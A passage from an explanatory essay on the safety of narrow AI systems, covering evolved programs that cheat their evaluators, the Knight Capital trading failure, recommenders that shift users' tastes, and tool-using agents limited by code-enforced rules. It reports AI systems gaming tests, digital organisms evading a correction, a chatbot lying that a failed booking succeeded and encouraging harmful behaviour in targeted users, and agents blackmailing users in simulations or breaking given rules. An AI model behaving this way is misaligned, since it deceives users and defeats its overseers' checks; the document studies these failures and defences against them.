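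Recent systems have the same weakness. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the earlier collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 cases from across machine learning and conclude that the pattern is not limited to evolutionary methods. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the changes to each program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems and sometimes saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a quantity had to be positive everywhere but the checking program tested it only at separate points, the system could exploit the gaps between them.

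Evaluators can lack even very simple checks. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), evolved programs chose which stored data a language model should keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that the list they returned was the right length, and evolution produced a program that exploited the omission. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can dominate the choice of parents because of its inflated score and spread through the whole population. Its remedy is a separate AI agent that reads each candidate's code and excludes any program it suspects of cheating from the choice of parents.

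### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The second program, SMARS, was neither trained nor evolved. It was the order router at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. SMARS received customers' orders from the firm's other systems. For each of these "parent" orders, it sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated what went wrong on 1 August 2012. The account below comes from its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

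The fault was in an old router function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange planned a new scheme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The flag started the new function on the other seven, but on the missed server it still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

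The scheme opened on 1 August. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it rapidly sent out child orders and kept sending them after it had traded enough shares. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but didn't notify the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. This averaged nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 trades a second.

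Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. The prices of 37 stocks changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. A competitor soon acquired the firm, according to Min and Borch's *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022).

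Every child order was an ordinary instruction to buy or sell shares, which is all such a program ever sends. The harm came from where the orders went and how fast they were sent. If the router had been writing to a file on a test machine, the same fault would only have filled that file with orders. A clerk phoning in one order a minute would have sent only 45 in the same 45 minutes.

Knight also had little to slow the router down. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block an order. The main tool for monitoring risk relied on people watching a screen, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but the system wasn't designed to raise alarms and nobody acted on the e-mails. The firm had no procedure for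 halting the router when it malfunctioned. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew.

The effects of an order depend on other traders, so the router's closed action space was never a reason to think it safe. Its lack of any model of the world outside its task didn't make it safe either. It didn't even have the information that its orders were complete.

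The router had some instrumental reach, because it could commit billions of dollars of Knight's money and some sequences of orders would have made a profit. But nothing in the program compared sequences of orders by how much they would earn, so it sent orders regardless of whether they would make or lose money.

The fault made the router less of an agent. While the counter worked, the program sent orders, checked how many shares had traded and stopped when it had finished. Without the counter, it no longer responded to the results of its actions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: reaching a goal without detailed instructions, affecting the world without human mediation, pursuing a measurable objective and planning over a long period. The router had a high degree of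 unmediated effect on the world but little of the other three characteristics. The paper treats agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs, and Knight's losses show how much damage a bug can do when a program's outputs take effect directly.

### Ordinary bugs

A natural reply is that both failures were ordinary programming errors and that people found them. A tic-tac-toe program can refuse coordinates above some limit. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. It fined the firm $12 million in what it called its first enforcement action under a market access rule (SEC, 2013). *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes regulations that require trading firms to test and monitor their algorithms continuously and to be able to pause trading immediately.

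Min and Borch are less confident that good practice is enough. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave people little time to step in. They argue that automated markets fit that description. They still recommend careful procedures within firms, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's, but add that some precautions can make the wider market less stable. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, for example, US share values fell by $1 trillion in under half an hour, and many firms made the fall worse by withdrawing from trading. Knight had no quick recovery, but *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* points out that markets have recovered from flash crashes within minutes, because people realise that the cause is a malfunction and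 not bad economic news.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts that a program can do great harm without having aims of its own, so they can't also argue that a system is safe merely because it doesn't want or understand anything.

Unlike the machines that Omohundro described, neither program worked against its repair. The router didn't conceal its orders from the monitoring tool or look for another route to the exchanges when the staff stepped in. Removing the new code made things worse only because of the old code that was left on the servers, and the same would have happened if the router had been unable to detect the change. Once people understood the fault, they could fix it without expecting the program to respond.

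This is less secure for evolved programs, because selection may continue after the repair. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria had the system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

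Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the main environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from faster copying afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

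These organisms could not understand a test, just as the tic-tac-toe network could not understand computer memory. They adapted to the correction because Ofria's system kept producing variants, and the ones that got past the test left more copies. The same could have happened in the tournament. If the other programs had refused distant squares and the network had kept evolving against them, selection would have favoured whatever won next, whether better play or exploiting another bug.

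Knight's router could not change in this way, because only its programmers could change its code. But firms now build models that generate their own trading strategies, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which introduces a book by Christian Borch. If such a model keeps learning from its profits after engineers add a new restriction, it may learn to evade it, as Ofria's organisms evolved to evade the test.

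## Recommender systems, which choose from a list but act on people

A recommender system decides which video, post or product to show someone next. It can only pick items that the platform already holds, just as a chess engine can only pick legal moves. It shows an item, records the response (a click, a like, the minutes watched), updates its estimate of what that user responds to, then picks again. Unlike the effect of a chess move on the board, the effect of a video on the person watching it isn't set by any rules. That person may come back the next day with a new interest or opinion, and the recommender then chooses for a slightly different user.

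So a recommender's action space isn't closed, however short the list it chooses from. A recommender affects people whenever it works as intended, whereas Knight Capital's router did large-scale damage only because of a bug.

The other two reasons for calling a narrow system harmless are stronger for recommenders. A recommender does model people, but its task requires it to predict only how they respond to items. All it can gain is a user who clicks more readily. Those clicks earn the company money, but the recommender can't spend that money on computing power or use the clicks to stay switched on.

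### Two items and two horizons

Suppose a platform shows a user one of two items, A or B, and then chooses between the same two items again. The user clicks A with probability 0.5, and seeing A doesn't change their tastes. They click B with probability 0.4 the first time they see it, but seeing it once raises that probability to 0.8.

| Shown first | Shown second | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
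| A | A | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| A | B | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| B | A | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | B | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows A. The user hasn't changed, so it shows A again and expects 1.0 clicks in total. A system that looks two steps ahead compares all four rows and shows B twice, giving up 0.1 expected clicks on the first step to gain 0.3 on the second. The two systems have the same menu, user and objective, so only the longer horizon makes changing the user worthwhile. Changing the user's taste is an instrumental goal, much as staying on was for the chess engine that modelled its operator.

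With a longer horizon, a system can gain by giving up more clicks at first. Suppose nobody clicks item C the first time, but users click it with probability 0.8 from then on. Over two steps, C gets 0.8 expected clicks and A gets 1.0. Over three steps C is slightly ahead, with 1.6 against 1.5, and over ten it gets 7.2 against 5.0. Designers can also make the horizon gradual with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the value of each later step. In the two-step example, B beats A when 0.4 + 0.8γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above one third. A system can learn by trial and error to show B twice, just as the chess engine could learn to keep its operator from stopping the game.

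A short-sighted system can change people too. If it shows B once at random, perhaps to gather data, the user's taste shifts so that they click B 80% of the time, and the system shows B from then on. The system changed the user's taste without having any incentive to do so. A change in users is therefore weak evidence that a recommender was optimizing for that change.

Arguments about recommenders often combine three separate claims: that there is an incentive to change users, that deployed systems act on it, and that the effect on people is large. The arithmetic above supports only the first, and only for users whose tastes respond in this way.

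### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what happens when an algorithm changes its own future inputs. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score better by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. Making a system short-sighted ought to hide the incentive to change users.

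They tested this with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous choice, cooperating or defecting each round. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. With γ set to 0, the next round's score doesn't count, so the agent should defect, and agents with ordinary training did.

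The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The rewards stayed the same and each learner was still short-sighted, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited later from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher when the outer loop compared learners, and it copied them.

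Agents sometimes cooperated even without the outer loop. Under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, agents with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly repeats its actions tends to be cooperating in the same rounds in which it is rewarded for having cooperated before, so Q-learning can credit the reward to the wrong action.

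Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They programmed the simulated users to become more interested in articles similar to those they saw, and to come back less often if they disliked the top article. Recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner, and they changed users' interests faster and further. The outer loop produced less change at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the users' reactions were programmed, the results are evidence about training methods and not about real news readers. As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier choices. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

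Companies also create an outer loop when they compare versions of a recommender. A platform that tests two versions for several weeks and keeps the one that retains more users is selecting for effects that build up over weeks, even if both versions choose every item by its immediate click rate.

### Measuring an induced preference shift

An *induced preference shift* is the difference between the tastes people develop under a particular recommender and the tastes they would otherwise have had. It is hard to determine what those other tastes would have been. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses two baselines, the tastes users started with and the tastes they would develop if the recommender picked items at random. Random picks stand in for having no recommender.

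They represent an item *x* and a user's tastes *u* as lists of numbers, and multiply the two together to get the user's engagement with the item. The size of a shift is then

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ(baseline)]

where *x*ₜ is the item the user chose at step *t* and E stands for the expected value. *D* is the extra engagement that the chosen items get because the user's tastes have moved. In the two-item example, showing B twice earns 1.2 clicks from the tastes it creates. The original tastes would have given it 0.8, so *D* is 0.4. For A shown twice, *D* is 0.

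Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders on simulated users, whose tastes drifted towards whatever the feed could satisfy more easily. Users behaved less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could score higher by leading them towards those tastes. The totals below rate each recommender's choices by the tastes users ended up with and by the two baselines.

| Recommender | Users' actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random items |
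|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items it recommended would have been worth nothing to the users as they were at the start. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far.

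The penalty added both baseline scores to the objective. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company might not accept. How well a penalty works also depends on its weight. If a designer adds clicks as judged by original tastes to the two-item example, with equal weight, showing A twice scores 1.0 + 1.0 and showing B twice scores 1.2 + 0.8, so they tie at 2.0. A wins only if the original tastes count for more than the new ones.

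Someone who learns to enjoy opera and someone who gets hooked on gambling videos could produce the same *D*, so *D* alone doesn't show whether a change in taste is harmful. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. They use the measure to flag a recommender for closer inspection before a company deploys it. They also showed that a model trained only on past choices could rank the recommenders in the right order.

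They also set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they warn that this won't hold in every real setting. By their account, as of 2022 nobody had measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice.

### Chatbots that train on approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is in the same feedback loop as a recommender, though it writes its replies instead of choosing them from a list. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

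In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so it learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to do this within a few rounds.

Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers reran the second setting with a group in which only 2% of users would. The chatbot identified those users from cues in their background information and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

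Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to fix the problem. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the deception changed form. The chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Ofria's digital organisms similarly got around their test because selection continued after the repair.

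Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two replies, so a system can learn to manipulate people without a long horizon if a lie earns approval immediately. A longer horizon matters when the influence comes first and the reward comes later, as with item B. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect the harm to grow as training methods for long horizons improve, but their experiments don't show that.

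The users were also simulated, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They didn't train on real people because of cost and ethical problems. They cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

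Whether a real recommender has an incentive to change its users depends on what its designers reward. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X, formerly Twitter, published new code for its feed in January 2026. The documentation, xAI's *x algorithm*, describes how a model predicts the user's likelihood of engaging with a post in each of several ways, and how the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. Ranking posts this way gives a post no direct credit for changing what the user will click next week.

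Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, does optimise for the long run. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a system, fully launched in the company's app, that aims to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, with no fixed end point. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later system that optimises the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. When Kuaishou tried the later system on 20% of users of its short-video feed in late 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a live-streaming feed, total revenue rose by 38.64%.

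So at least one large platform has deployed recommenders with the longer horizon that makes changing users worthwhile. The gains may not have come from changing users, because people also return sooner to an app that has become better at finding what they already like. We can't tell which happened from watch time and retention. A company could find out using Carroll's baselines, by comparing the tastes of users under a long-horizon recommender with those of users who got a short-sighted or random feed.

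Long-run strategies are also hard to learn from the data companies have. The recommender in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains on the returns from whole sessions, but only on records of sessions in which another recommender made the choices. To correct for this, its developers weight each choice by the ratio of the new recommender's probability of making it to the old one's, and multiply these ratios across steps. If the new recommender were twice as likely to make each of ten choices, that session would get a weight of 2^10, or 1,024. A few such sessions could outweigh all the others, so the developers limit how many ratios they multiply.

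YouTube had a related problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises live experiments from 2019 in which YouTube's engineers capped each weight at *e*³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to *e*⁵, or about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. Limits like these make it harder for a recommender to learn that a sequence of items changes people, but they are engineering compromises, and better methods could allow looser limits.

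### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can show whether a change in ranking changes people, but not why a recommender produced its ranking. Most have focused on political attitudes, especially *affective polarisation*, or hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Researchers ran the largest early experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in collaboration with Meta, which owns both. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not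 changed significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the ranking on but pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Among 23,377 users, like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, against 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes moved detectably over the three months, and the researchers could rule out average effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.)

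These results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed's ranking quickly transforms people's politics, but weaker evidence about any effects the ranking had already had. Participants had used the ranked feeds before the experiments began, and removing an influence doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the study period, so the control group wasn't seeing the usual ranking.

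*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching a ranked feed both on and off. In 2023, when X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta studies. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Neither switch affected polarisation or party loyalty.

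The ranked feed probably led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. As in the two-item example, what the system shows now changes what the person chooses later. But a feed that ranks posts only by predicted engagement could have this effect by accident. The result also comes from the roughly one in four participants who had been using the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users.

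Researchers have also changed feeds without a platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,256 X users were given a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up for some users and down for others.

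An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that after a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting difference.

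*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest test so far. It tried five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, with 9,386 people, over six months around the same election. Some methods promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added reliable news. Together, the five methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States, the gap grows by that much in roughly two and a half years on average, but the effect on the researchers' broader index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. The test found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The browser extension used in the test worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change phone feeds, and Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more.

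Active time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day under the new rankings, although it fell on Facebook and Reddit. X's own ranking evidently did not maximize these people's desktop use, which is inconsistent with the idea that the recommender had already found the best way to keep people using the site.

A small average effect can still include a large effect on a few users. Suppose a recommender shifted 2% of its users, the same share that Williams's chatbot singled out, by a full standard deviation and left everyone else alone. The average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. They found no significant differences in the effect by ideology, political sophistication or digital literacy, but susceptible users might not share any of those traits. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, so 2% would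 be about 4.6 million people.

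## Language models given tools

A language model that only writes text affects the world through its readers, much as a recommender does through its viewers. It can advise someone to sell their shares or delete a file, but nothing happens until that person acts. They might spot a mistake or ask somebody else first, and the company running the model can filter out a harmful reply before anyone reads it.

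Those safeguards disappear when software carries out whatever the model writes. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that nobody can filter an e-mail after it is sent or a file deletion after it happens. Harm can also build up over a series of actions, each of which changes the files, databases or websites that the model responds to next.

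### How a tool call works

A *tool* is a function that a model can have other software run. Developers give the model a written description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the information it needs. An airline's assistant might have a tool called cancel_ticket, which needs a ticket number. When a customer wants to cancel a flight, four things happen:

1. The model writes a structured request, such as cancel_ticket(4071), instead of a reply to the customer.
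2. The software around the model recognises the request and checks its format.
3. The software runs the function, which cancels the ticket in the airline's database.
4. The result, either a confirmation or an error message, goes back to the model as text.

A *tool call* is a request that a language model writes as text and other software executes as a command. Its effect depends on the program that receives the text, as with a chess engine's move "e2e4".

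Repeating these steps turns the model into an agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either calls a tool or replies to the user at each step. Every result becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step. To move a passenger to another flight, the assistant might look up the booking, search for seats and try to reserve one. If the seat is taken, the tool returns an error and the model can try a different flight.

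Tools determine what an agent can do, but not how much it does without asking. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), that depends on how the agent is configured. Siri asks for the user's input at most steps, whereas people can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to take many steps from a single instruction.

### Moves and commands

A chess position has about 35 legal moves. An agent that can type commands into a computer has far more options. With 95 printable characters, there are 95^20, or about 4 × 10^39, possible 20-character commands.

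Most of those are gibberish, and as with board games, the number doesn't determine safety. Ignoring captures and passes, players can make the first 16 moves of a game of Go in 361 × 360 × … × 346, or about 6 × 10^40, different ways, and all of them lead to another Go position.

The effect of a command can't be determined from its text alone. The command "python run.py" is 13 characters long, and it runs whatever program is in the file run.py. What happens next depends on the contents of that file, what else is on the computer, which networks the computer can reach and whose passwords it stores. The same command might print the date on one machine and pay a thousand invoices on another. A person could therefore read and approve every possible command of up to 20 characters without knowing what this one would do.

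The agent may also have written run.py itself a moment earlier. In that case, unlike a chess engine, which can't add a new kind of piece to the board, the agent has expanded its own action space by making a tool that no person gave it.

### What 177,000 public tools do

Stein's study of 177,436 tools shows which actions developers have made available to agents. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools to language models. A small program called an MCP server provides one or more tools, and any agent that supports the format can use them.

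Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark, and added more servers from Smithery, an online registry. Stein then removed duplicates and used a language model to check that each project was a real server with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates.

The study sorts tools by what they do. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse or plan, and *action* tools change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending money. It also sorts them by whether they work in a *constrained* environment, such as one company's service for sending cryptocurrency, or an *unconstrained* one, such as a web browser or a computer screen where the tool can click anywhere.

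| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Constrained environment | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| Unconstrained environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Most published tools only read data, and most work within one service, but users disproportionately download tools that act and tools with the fewest limits. These are often the same tools. Action tools were involved in 94% of downloads of servers for unconstrained environments, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments.

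Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people adopted tools for controlling browsers and whole computers. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs such as running computer systems. Finance was the main exception, and the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. There were also a few tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. However, a tool for a high-stakes job often does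 a less risky part of it. The medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

Agents also increasingly help build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These signs don't show that an AI decided what to build, and Stein treats tools that AI both conceives and creates as a future possibility.

The data have several weaknesses. A download means that someone installed a server, not that an agent called its tools. Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so each download of a server with one popular search tool and nine rarely used action tools would add nine uses to the action total. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. The data also leave out companies' private tools and the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT.

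A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the labels. Fourteen people who checked samples agreed with 81% of its labels for perception, reasoning and action. Six people agreed with only 72% of its labels for the environment, which is low when there are only two options. The shift towards action tools is therefore better established than the shift towards unconstrained environments, which was also smaller, from 41% to 50% of downloads. Both shifts are in what developers install and try out, which may differ from what ordinary businesses let agents do.

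### One assistant with more and more tools

An online shop could let the same language model do very little or a great deal. Suppose the shop starts with an assistant that only answers questions about refunds.

The claim that a narrow system has no model of the world outside its task is false even for a language model that only answers questions. The model learns from text about almost everything, including banks, passwords, computers and the people who switch them off. An instruction to discuss only refunds limits what the model writes about but doesn't remove that knowledge, and the model still has it at every later stage, when it is given tools.

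The action space isn't closed either, because no rules determine how customers respond to what they read. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled. But the assistant still has almost no instrumental reach, because its replies can't get it money, computing power or access unless a person hands them over.

**Issuing refunds up to a limit.** The shop then adds a tool that can refund up to $50. Before each refund, ordinary code checks the amount, whether the order belongs to this customer, and whether the shop has already refunded it. The assistant can now lose the shop's money without anyone's approval.

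Ordinary transactions can add up quickly, as they did with Knight Capital's router. A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total, so ten thousand mistaken refunds of $50 would cost $500,000. If the code also caps total refunds at $5,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that a day on refunds, whatever the model writes.

The action space is still not strictly closed, because nobody can list everything customers might do with the money. But rules fix the direct effect of every refund and cap the loss. The assistant also still lacks instrumental reach, because the tool only returns money to the customers who paid it. The assistant can't use the tool to buy anything for itself.

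**Sending e-mail.** An e-mail is just an address, a subject and a message, but its effects depend on who receives it. A supplier might ship goods, a colleague might grant access to a database, and another company's software might process the message automatically. The daily limit on refunds doesn't restrict any of these effects, so the first ground now fails even in its weaker form.

The third ground is weaker too. The assistant still can't take money or access directly, but it can ask anyone for them. Stein mentions simulations in which agents blackmailed their users, which they could do because they had tools such as e-mail. The shop could restore most of the earlier safety by restricting the tool to sending a standard confirmation to the address on the order.

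**Running programs.** Finally, the shop lets the assistant write and run programs, perhaps to analyse sales. What the assistant can do now depends on the computer that runs them, so adding this tool can remove the limits on another. For example, if the computer stores a password for the payment system, the assistant could write a program that sends a $5,000 refund directly, without using the refund tool or its checks.

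With an internet connection, the assistant might also copy files elsewhere or start programs on other machines. None of the three grounds still applies. Stein reports that agents in real use have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it, can restore some of the limits if it has no passwords and no network connection.

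Access to tools doesn't by itself mean that an assistant will try to gain resources or stay switched on. An assistant that can run programs may well be able to take actions with these results and predict them, as Omohundro's argument requires. But the argument also requires the assistant's objective to give weight to these results, and whether it does depends on the assistant's training and task.

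### Keeping an agent to a few tools

The shop didn't have to give its assistant any tools beyond the refund tool. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University call an assistant like that a *domain-specific agent*, one with a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. A *general-purpose agent*, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT's agent mode, takes on open-ended tasks with broad tools such as a command line or control of the screen and keyboard. Both kinds can use the same language model. Most definitions wouldn't count a domain-specific agent as narrow AI, because its skills are broad, but it can still have much of a chess engine's safety because its tools limit what it can affect.

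The argument for domain-specific agents is that people can write down what the agents must not do and enforce it with ordinary code. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, of agents' security and safety. Only five gave checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for domain-specific agents.

They then examined the rules for an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. For example, code can compare the customer's identity with the name on the booking before the airline assistant cancels a ticket. AlphaZero's program similarly sets the probability of an illegal move to zero.

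In the experiments, every agent had the rules in its written instructions. Some agents also had code that blocked any call that broke an enforceable rule.

| Assistant and model | Tasks with a broken rule, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

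With the checks on, no agent could break any of these rules, because the code rejected every call that would have broken one. The more informative findings are that capable models often broke rules they had been given, and that blocking them didn't make them less useful. The gains on the airline test could be due to chance, since it had only 50 tasks, but the gains for the other two assistants were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent benefits from the error message, which explains the problem and lets it try something else.

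Narrower tools reduced rule-breaking even without the checks. In one version of the medical test, the agent had two general tools for sending requests to the records system, and it broke a rule in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools, it did so in 23%, although its success rate fell from 64% to 59%. When simulated users tried to trick the agent into breaking a rule, it did so in 78% of tasks with the general tools and 62% with the specific ones.

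These models are at least a generation behind the best ones now, and newer models may break fewer rules. Hong and colleagues accept that stronger models make fewer mistakes, and GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the airline tasks. They argue for the checks because a company may need certain actions to be impossible, and training can't guarantee that.

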